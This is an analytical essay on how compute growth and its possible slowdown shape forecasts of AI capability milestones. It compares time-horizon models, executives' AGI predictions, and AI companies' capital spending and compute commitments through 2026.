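Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. Horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did the compute that AI developers used for training and experiments. To work out what would happen to horizons if compute slowed down, they use Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, E for experimental compute and A for algorithmic efficiency. The argument has five steps:

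1. The horizon depends on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C). They don't need to know the function F in advance.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments: dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, and λ sets the returns to more experimental compute.
3. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles down once its top and bottom grow equally fast. From then on, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E.
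4. From the first step, the growth rate of Y is ε × (growth rate of A + growth rate of C). Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
5. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total. The growth rate of Y is then ε × (1 + λ/β) × the growth rate of total compute.

Since horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, ε must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so after such a slowdown, compute that had grown fourfold a year would grow twofold a year, and the horizon would take twice as long to double.

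Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β. With the algorithms fixed, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If experimental compute also grows tenfold, the horizon eventually becomes 7.7 times as long because the experiments lead to better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of compute's effect therefore comes from what developers learn by experimenting.

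### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the theory is right, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same methods, and its slope should be the same for every model family. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are suitable for testing this because each family comes in several sizes built with nearly identical methods. Whitfill and colleagues measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

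A single slope explains most of the variation within the groups, with an R² of 0.906 over 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The points flatten at the top of the compute range, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, which was too little for the largest one. Replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula raises R² to 0.949.

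The fit is good, but it covers only two families and tests only the first step of the argument. It provides no evidence that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute. A curve with diminishing returns (R² = 0.972) also fits slightly better than the line.

Evidence from newer models suggests that the slope could be too low. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles the 80% horizon. Cunningham and colleagues equate a tenfold gain in efficiency with about 15 points, or three doublings. Ten times the effective compute would then make the horizon eight times as long, compared with 2.8 times in the Llama and Qwen data. Both conversions are rough, but a gap this large makes it doubtful that one constant fits both old chatbots and new agents.

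### How far the dates move

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For future compute, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, which the press reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast that AI will be able to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

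Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they require falls in the slow years. One-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive only two years late. If returns diminish as the curved fit implies, that delay would grow to seven years, and the main forecast would be too optimistic.

A simpler example shows the effect of compute alone. A work-month is 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes log2(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the total is about 14 months. If compute growth halves at the start and nothing else changes, each doubling takes eight months and the total is about 27 months. The delay equals the original wait, so forecasters who think today's systems are further from the goal should expect a longer delay.

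They may be much further away on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A METR-style curve drawn through those two figures passes 50% at a little over two hours. Naam puts the 80% horizon for OpenAI's real tasks at about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

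| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | With compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, 50%) | 3.4 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 4 hours (METR's tasks, 80%) | 5.4 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 2.2 hours (OpenAI's research, 50%) | 6.2 | 25 months | 50 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's research, 80%) | 9.3 | 37 months | 74 months |

The last row is probably too optimistic even without a compute slowdown. In March, OpenAI's success rates for the same two groups of tasks were 23% and 13%. From March to October, the fitted 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, doubling roughly every five months, but the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. Each curve is based on only two points, which makes these estimates weak, though Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend.

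### What the model leaves out

The equation for algorithmic progress includes experimental compute but not human or AI researchers, so it rules out software-only acceleration by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. In an appendix, they add human staff, using OpenAI's headcount growth of 1.6-fold a year. They find that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

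AI could make research labour grow much faster than that. If labour grew tenfold a year while compute grew 4.5-fold, the same formula, with their weight of two thirds for labour, would put the cut at just under 30%. Giving compute the two-thirds weight instead would make the cut almost 40%. A survey of OpenAI's researchers supports a compute weight closer to two thirds. OpenAI reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those losses would hurt equally, the formula gives compute a weight of about 0.6.

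The 89-day doubling time is a bigger problem. It makes horizon growth about 2.4 times as fast as the seven-month trend. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, annual compute growth would have had to rise from 4.5-fold to about 36-fold. The supply records show nothing close to that rate, and OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by only 80% in 2025. Horizon growth since 2024 must have had another source, or the constant that links it to compute must have changed.

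Epoch AI found that the acceleration coincided with the release of reasoning models in 2024. The early growth in reinforcement learning behind those models took little extra compute. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower progress from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the compute budget. If that early growth explains the acceleration, total compute will soon determine the rate of progress again, and the proportional rule will become more accurate.

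If AI is speeding up the research, the rule will become less accurate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the idea that AI is doing so, for the most recent year at one company. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. The rule uses total research compute, which includes experiments, so METR's finding doesn't directly contradict the rule. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

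OpenAI's compute plans have grown since the projection that Whitfill and colleagues used, which brings their forecast dates forward. The effect is limited because horizon growth depends on how fast compute grows. If OpenAI had twice the projected compute in every year from 2027, the horizon would eventually be about 1.85 times as long as in the original forecast. That is a little less than one doubling, or under four months of progress at the recent pace and perhaps a year or more once growth has slowed. To remove the delay, OpenAI would have to keep multiplying its compute at the old rate after 2028.

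### The compute path in METR's simpler model

Other forecasts concern the automation of AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, includes both compute and labour. Its main equation is

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

where S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so the same staff gets more done. The share f itself rises with effective compute, C × S, along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%.

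Kwa assumes compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Annual growth then drops to twofold and declines gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. In his median simulation, AI has automated 99% of AI research by 2032. When he varied the model's parameters one at a time, the two that mattered most were how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate another share of the work.

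He didn't vary the compute path, but solving his equations with other paths shows how much it matters. With every parameter at the middle of its range, AI reaches 99% automation in early 2033, close to his median.

| Compute path | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year throughout | about 2032 |
| Kwa's path, slower after 2029 | about 2033 |
| Half of Kwa's growth rate from 2026 | about 2040 |

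The slowdown Kwa builds in delays his forecast by about a year, while halving compute growth from the start delays it by about seven. Compute has this much influence because, in his model, more of it both makes the AI systems more capable and allows more of the experiments that improve the algorithms. His forecast therefore depends more on compute than his sensitivity analysis suggests.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

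The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a more detailed model with 33 parameters. The model projects effective compute and estimates how much an AI company needs for an "automated coder", an AI that would make the company rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group began estimating that requirement in three ways: from time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). The three methods gave similar dates.

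A simplified version of the uplift method uses three estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters: AI made programmers twice as fast, the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This version leaves out compute, so a slowdown in compute growth would affect the forecast only if someone changed the doubling time by hand. In the full model, compute growth helps determine how fast uplift rises.

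The group hadn't updated its compute inputs since December 2025. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, said he had since come to expect more investment, which would make the dates earlier. All the forecasters assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so their dates don't account for pauses like OpenAI's.

The group's largest recent revision had little to do with compute. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030. Lifland moved his date about three years earlier because of evidence that AI was speeding up research.

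That evidence is fragile because it depends on assumptions about how hard the test questions were. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's 1.9-fold acceleration could range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold under other assumptions. At 1.1-fold, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and questions whether forecasts should depend so heavily on the exact points on one graph.

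For 2027, forecasters can mostly ignore the slowdown that others expect later. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in compute, algorithms or data over the next 12 months, although METR wasn't confident about this.

### How much of the disagreement is about compute

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, is 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic.

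| Forecast | Compute assumption | Milestone and date |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, November 2025 | OpenAI's 2025 projection, slower after 2028 | One-month tasks at 50%: 2033 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slower | 99% of AI research automated: 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Each expert's own | AGI: 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | No deliberate slowdown | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 |

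The dates are for different milestones, so the gaps between them only partly reflect disagreement. Compute explains little of the gap between Kwa and the AI Futures Project, because Kwa chose his compute path after 2030 to approximate theirs. They differ mainly over how quickly AI will automate research and how much that will speed research up. Kwa also criticises their model for being sensitive to whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the last. He found that changing this assumption could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, a much larger shift than any of the compute slowdowns above produces.

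Compute assumptions could explain more of the gap between Kwa's forecast and the expert panel's. Halving compute growth delays his date to about 2040, still a decade before the panel's median. The panel's definition of AGI must account for some of the remaining gap, since automating AI research is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in nearly every occupation. It is impossible to say how much the definition accounts for, because a median date doesn't show how much compute the experts assumed.

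A forecaster can expect progress to slow and still expect AGI soon. Toby Ord, who argues that reinforcement learning is running out of easy gains, wrote in a 2026 forum discussion that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR Time Horizons* predicts a similar slowdown for a similar reason, yet its median forecast for AGI is only three years away.

Assumptions about compute growth also widen disagreements over forecast dates that begin with other questions. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project noted that it projects slower growth in compute and human labour in later years. Someone who doubts that AI is speeding up research will move the date from 2027 into the early 2030s, when compute is likely to be growing more slowly, and this delays the date further.

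## What AI companies have said about hardware and dates

Unlike most of the forecasters above, the people who run AI companies rarely publish their assumptions about compute, although they know more about unreleased models and how many chips they have ordered. They also have something to sell, and they mean different things by AGI.

| Speaker | Goal | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Superintelligence perhaps "a few thousand days" after September 2024 |
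| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI": smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks | Possibly 2026; later, "late 2026 or early 2027" |
| Jensen Huang, formerly Nvidia | AI that does well on any test people take | Within five years of March 2024 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | Roughly even odds by 2030 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "Superintelligence" | None, but "in sight" in July 2025 |
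| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years from November 2025 |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | Human-level intelligence | None, but expects language models to lose their central role by about 2030 |

### Altman's breakthrough and his $7 trillion

On 16 January 2024, nine months before his claim about current hardware, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said of AI's energy needs, "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough." Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024) reports that he expected AI to consume far more power than people thought. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) reports that he named fusion, or solar power with storage, as likely answers. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reprinted the remark on 20 August 2026.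 Its headline called the remark a reality check on the path to superintelligent AI, which could be mistaken for a retreat from his hardware claim, but the article explains that he was talking about energy.

Altman's remark concerns how much AI the world can power, which matters most for serving AI to everyone. He didn't say how much AI he meant by "there", so the claim is hard to refute. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025 without any electricity from fusion, so he can only be right about a much larger scale. He also had a financial stake in fusion, having put $375 million of his own money into the fusion company Helion Energy in 2021, according to Reuters.

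A few weeks after Davos, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the world's chip production. The Verge's *The latest rumor about Sam Altman’s AI chip-building dream* quotes the Journal's comparison with the previous year's global chip sales of $527 billion, about one-thirteenth of that sum. Altman later denied saying he was raising $7 trillion. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* implies that the sum, along with 36 new chip plants, conflicts with his October 2024 answer, but they are compatible if "current hardware" means the current kind of chip.

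The Journal, however, described the money as a way to end the shortage of chips for training language models, whereas Altman's own writing puts more weight on running them for users. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he argued that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource mostly for the rich. The essay is also the source of the "few thousand days" mentioned in Metacast's *How To Build The Future* (2024). Two thousand days from the essay is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. Altman added that it might take longer, so nobody will be able to show that the prediction is wrong for years.

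### Knowing how to build AGI

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". This goes further than his answer on Reddit. If OpenAI already had the method, it would need no further discovery, only engineering and a large enough training run. Two weeks later he told followers on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and that they should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

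Altman gave no date for AGI and did not say how much compute it would require. He had reasons to sound confident, since OpenAI was about to announce Stargate, a data centre project that needed outside investors. The definition of AGI also mattered commercially, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025) calls him "notorious for overpromising" and says he had recently lowered OpenAI's bar for AGI.

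At another Reddit session at the end of that month, Kevin Weil said that OpenAI was still getting better models from more compute, which was largely why it needed Stargate. He added that a growing number of users raised demand for compute. At the same session, Altman said that he now found a "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves itself, more plausible than he once had.

In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain requires ten times the resources. This agrees with the shape of the regression on released models. It also shows how he could believe both that the method works and that a shortage of compute limits progress.

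### A shortage and a double count

Altman has named several obstacles since then. The notes to his Conversations with Tyler episode, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, describe energy as the binding constraint on building chips. Around the end of that year he told CMSWire that "we have always been in a compute deficit", but added that OpenAI had some flexibility if its timing or calculations turned out slightly wrong. In February 2026 he listed a "mega supply chain disruption" among the biggest risks to the industry, as Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman concerned by possible effect of supply chain disruption*.

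His phrase "this very supply constrained environment" dates from autumn 2026, when he was arguing against people who expect to run open models on their own computers (the Indian Express quotes the whole passage). He said memory in a home computer is busy perhaps 5% of the time, so a shortage makes it better to pool memory in data centres. By his figure, pooled memory in constant use could do up to 20 times as much work. He was discussing how to *serve* AI with scarce memory chips, not whether AGI needs better ones.

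Then, at a Semafor event on 16 November 2026, he gave a warning that sounds like the opposite. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, quotes him as saying that many chip makers expect to sell most of their volume to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, and that they all approach the supply chain "assuming that we’re going to buy all of their chips". According to the Chinese translation of his remarks in 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), he explained that when there was basically one chip supplier, it could ask companies like his what they expected to need and estimate its market from their answers. With many suppliers, the same method counts the same customer's demand several times.

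A shortage and a double count can exist together. Suppose the leading laboratories will buy 10 gigawatts of AI chips in a year, and five chip makers each plan to sell them 4 gigawatts. The chip makers will then ask for enough memory for 20 gigawatts. If the memory makers can supply only enough for 8, memory is short by either total, but a memory maker that builds factories for 20 will eventually have more capacity than it needs. Altman himself distinguished the shortage from the double count. In the same conversation he spoke of a "memory supply shortage", according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy a lot of RAM for their own computer"*, and Constantin (2026), in *‘Heroes have flaws’*, reports that he called the data centre buildout solid. Duprey takes his worry to be about timing rather than long-run demand.

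Suppliers' statements fit that reading. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that demand exceeds supply, and the memory maker Micron said it couldn't see when the two would balance. Both were describing present orders, which would include any double-counted demand. Altman will have been right if several chip makers write down unsold chips while OpenAI and Anthropic are still growing.

Altman's gain from the warning is less obvious. A large buyer normally wants suppliers to build too much, because that lowers prices, and in TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments* he says he has long argued for more memory production. But OpenAI now designs chips as well. It unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip, in June 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026) reports that Altman visited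 Samsung, SK Group and TSMC that autumn and that Jalapeño might use Samsung's newest memory. OpenAI competes with other chip designers for the same suppliers' output, so it could benefit if Samsung trusted those designers' sales forecasts less.

### Amodei's dates

Amodei has given more dates than any other head of a large AI company. In August 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

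Amodei's definition of powerful AI in the essay includes the ability to run millions of copies on the resources used to train it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this matched the clusters companies would have by about 2027. This relies on the ratio of training to running compute worked out in the first section. His prediction therefore covers both training and running the AI, and it depends on clusters that didn't exist when he wrote. He hasn't claimed that the hardware of 2024 was enough, and he has limited how much compute Anthropic buys in case the date slips.

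On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. He also wrote that AI had started to improve itself across the industry. He would have little reason to ask for a slower pace if he expected a chip shortage to impose one. The essay is indirect evidence that he doesn't expect limited compute to slow progress enough, even though Anthropic had been rationing its service that spring.

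His interests give him reasons both for and against these positions. Predicting early dates helps a company attract investors, and Anthropic was about to list its shares when Altman spoke in November. A coordinated slowdown would reduce Anthropic's growth somewhat, but it would also make it harder for followers to catch up. Altman agreed with the call, and Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models.

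### Huang, Google and Zuckerberg

Jensen Huang led Nvidia for 33 years until he resigned on 12 November 2026 (Observer, *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings*, 2026). Although he profited whenever an AI company decided it needed more chips, he made fun of Altman's $7 trillion plan, in what DIGITIMES headlined as a roast of Altman. Huang argued that computers would keep getting faster, so the world would need far fewer of them than a calculation based on today's models would suggest. Altman's plan would also have funded competitors to Nvidia. By March 2025 Huang was telling customers that reasoning models and agents needed about a hundred times more computation than the industry had expected a year earlier. The two statements are compatible if demand grows faster than chips improve, but each served Nvidia's interests when he made it.

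Huang's five-year date for AGI depends on defining it by test performance, and he said in the same talk that it could take much longer under other definitions. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. Fridman had defined it as an AI able to start and run a technology company worth a billion dollars, and Huang added that such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. By Fridman's definition, existing hardware is already running an AGI, but few others in this debate would accept that definition.

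Google's leaders have been more specific, saying that they are short of serving capacity. CNBC reported in November 2025 that Amin Vahdat, who runs the company's AI infrastructure, had told staff that Google must double this capacity every six months. That is a fourfold increase each year and a thousandfold increase in five years, slightly faster than the growth Epoch AI estimates for the whole world's inference capacity. Google sells cloud computing and can charge more during a shortage, but Vahdat was speaking to employees who had to meet the target.

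In early 2026 Hassabis said that the shortage of memory chips was holding up research as well as deployment, because a laboratory needs many chips to test whether a new idea works at a large enough scale. He also thinks that AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, so in his view progress depends on both new ideas and the compute to test them.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that the researchers he was trying to hire asked for few people reporting to them and as many chips as possible, and that Meta wanted to offer the most compute per researcher. He was recruiting at the time, but researchers who can choose their employer have no reason to ask for chips they don't need, so their preference is better evidence of a need for compute than his. A year earlier he had predicted that energy would limit data centres before money did. That was an opinion about how fast they could be built,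 and he has never said how much compute superintelligence takes.

### Sutskever and LeCun on missing ideas

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He argued that scaling had given companies a low-risk way to spend money, but that making training runs another hundred times larger wouldn't transform what the models can do. He said the models lack people's ability to generalise from little experience, so the field had to return to research, this time with big computers.

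He supported this with examples of earlier discoveries that had taken little compute. The 2012 network AlexNet used two graphics chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used at most 64 in any experiment, which he said was equivalent to about two of today's chips. His estimate was high, since 64 of Nvidia's P100 chips, the best of that generation, had a combined rating of about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly half that of a single B300.

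One weakness of the examples is that they count only the experiments that worked. For the invented search in the first section, they would include only the last of a thousand trials. The Transformer's lead over older designs also grows with compute, so a small experiment would have shown only part of its value. Sutskever accepts that research takes some compute and that the best finished system takes a great deal, but he denies that a laboratory needs the largest budget to find the next idea. His claim serves the interests of Safe Superintelligence, which has far less money than OpenAI, but it would be wrong only if every important method of the next few years came from the laboratories with the largest budgets.

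LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to found a company that builds a different kind of model, trained to predict how the physical world behaves. He has called large language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence, partly because of a calculation he posted in 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if two million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry ten bytes a second, the child has received about 10^15 bytes. He put the text used to train the largest language models at about 2 × 10^13 bytes, a fiftieth as much. The comparison is loose, since most of what the eye sees doesn't change from one second to the next, and people born blind develop normal intelligence. But if he is right that text lacks something essential, the required loss is below the lowest loss the scaling law allows, so adding chips won't achieve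 it.

LeCun doesn't think the industry is wasting its data centres, however. In January 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheaply trained models frightened investors in chips, he replied that much of the money was going into inference, because serving assistants to billions of people takes a lot of compute. That same month he said that within five years, by January 2030, nobody sensible would use current types of language model as the central part of an AI system.

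### Predictions that have come due

Most of the dates in the first table are still ahead. The nearer predictions allow a partial check.

| Prediction | Due | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: a model that passes for an educated person for an hour | August 2025 to August 2026 | Roughly right for conversation in writing |
| Altman, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents arrived; the effect on output was hard to measure |
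| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed for the industry; disputed at Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that can produce novel insights | End of 2026 | Largely met in mathematics |
| Altman, October 2025: an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own definition |

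Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90% figure already held within Anthropic. The company later reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. He was therefore wrong about the date, but much closer than a sceptic's prediction in early 2025 would have been. In mathematics, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and then results on nearly 400 other open problems. The Indian Express reports that some mathematicians in effect accused the company of plagiarism over the Navier–Stokes solution.

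The research intern is the most relevant goal to hardware, because Altman expected it to run on a specific quantity, hundreds of thousands of graphics chips. That is a small part of the world's stock and within reach of several companies. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the goal, defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its agents still failed at most of the longer research tasks in October, so the definition must allow for many failures. OpenAI's target for a fully automated researcher is March 2028.

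Predictions about particular abilities came true on time or about a year late, but companies were both improving their methods and buying many more chips over that period, so these results don't support one view of hardware over the other.

### Which contradictions remain

Several statements that seem to conflict are about different uses of hardware. Altman can want trillions of dollars' worth of new chips and still consider the existing design adequate. LeCun can defend spending on inference hardware while rejecting the models that companies run on it. Vahdat's target is for serving capacity, which would be needed just as urgently if AGI never came.

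Altman claims that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, Hassabis thinks one or two breakthroughs are probably missing, and Sutskever and LeCun think something fundamental is missing. Naming the use doesn't reconcile these views, because they disagree about whether discovery is finished. Altman's position is the weakest of these because of his remark to followers on X and his changing definitions. The other three, who are among the field's most accomplished researchers and have competing commercial interests, all reject it in some form.

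Hassabis and Sutskever agree that general AI still needs new ideas, but they differ over how much compute it takes to find them. Sutskever is probably right that work on a good idea can start on a few chips. But OpenAI lacked the compute to try the new reasoning techniques on GPT-4.5, and the flaw in Kaplan's scaling rule did not show up in small models. Checking an idea at the size where it matters takes a lot of compute, and on that narrower point the evidence supports Hassabis.

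## What infrastructure spending shows about expected timelines

A company's spending should be a more reliable guide to when it expects AGI than its executives' interviews, because an executive loses little by predicting AGI too early, while a company that orders too many chips can go bankrupt. But purchases also depend on many other things, and the published totals combine money that companies have already paid with commitments they can still cancel.

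### Capex and OpenAI's plans

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft publish their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on lasting assets such as chips and buildings.

| Year | Capex of the four | Growth | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | | spent |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | 64% | spent |
| 2026 | $720 to $740 billion | 76% to 80% | $515 billion spent by September, the rest planned |
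| 2027 | $1,000 to $1,163 billion | 37% to 59% | outsiders' estimates |

The first figure is based on Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which reports that the four companies spent 84% as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024. The second is a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported earlier in 2026. For 2027, the companies have offered only phrases such as "meaningfully more" (Amazon) and "increase significantly" (Google). Fitzgerald guesses a trillion dollars, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* gives Bank of America's higher estimate, which may cover a few more companies. Either total would mean slower percentage growth than in 2026.

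Three of the four companies no longer bring in enough cash to cover this spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Google, Meta and Amazon together spent about $45 billion more than their businesses brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A year earlier, they had $36 billion left over. Only Microsoft still had a surplus.

OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, but the press has reported its projected spending on compute through 2030 several times.

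| Reported | Compute spending through 2030 |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | about $600 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion |
| September 2026, from a July presentation | $856 billion |

OpenAI's February target for compute spending was $600 billion. It reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*) and then to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The same presentation projects that revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a total of $840 billion over the five years (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). After compute and $262 billion of other costs, OpenAI would be $278 billion short. The $122 billion it raised in March would run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI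 forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*.

The revenue forecast is better evidence about timelines than the compute figure. Revenue of $350 billion would make OpenAI one of the largest companies in the world, but it is under 1% of annual global wages (around $50 trillion, by Dwarkesh Patel's rough figure). If OpenAI were sure that by 2028 it would have an AI that could do most economically valuable work, it would probably forecast more. The forecast is consistent with OpenAI expecting rapid but ordinary growth, or with it averaging over some futures where it has AGI and others where it just has a good software business.

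### Paid, owed, cancellable and announced

Anthropic's commitments are easier to examine because the company filed a prospectus (an S-1) before selling shares to the public, but newspapers have published very different totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* contrasts a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, from an earlier confidential draft, with MarketWatch's $807 billion, which includes arrangements that Anthropic could still leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the amended filing of 10 November gives $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing.

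The amounts below come mainly from the contract list in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Kind of money | Example | Amount | Who loses if demand fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Capex of the four, January to September 2026 | $515 billion | Their shareholders and lenders |
| Owed whether or not Anthropic uses it | Anthropic's minimum purchases from Google, Amazon and Microsoft | at least $269 billion | Anthropic, then the sellers if it can't pay |
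| Cancellable | Anthropic's rental of chips from SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | SpaceXAI, once Anthropic gives 90 days' notice |
| Reserved, on conditions | Google-designed chips for Anthropic, 2028 to 2031 | $125 to $150 billion | Depends on what suppliers deliver |
| Announced | Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI | $100 billion | Nobody, for the part that never came |

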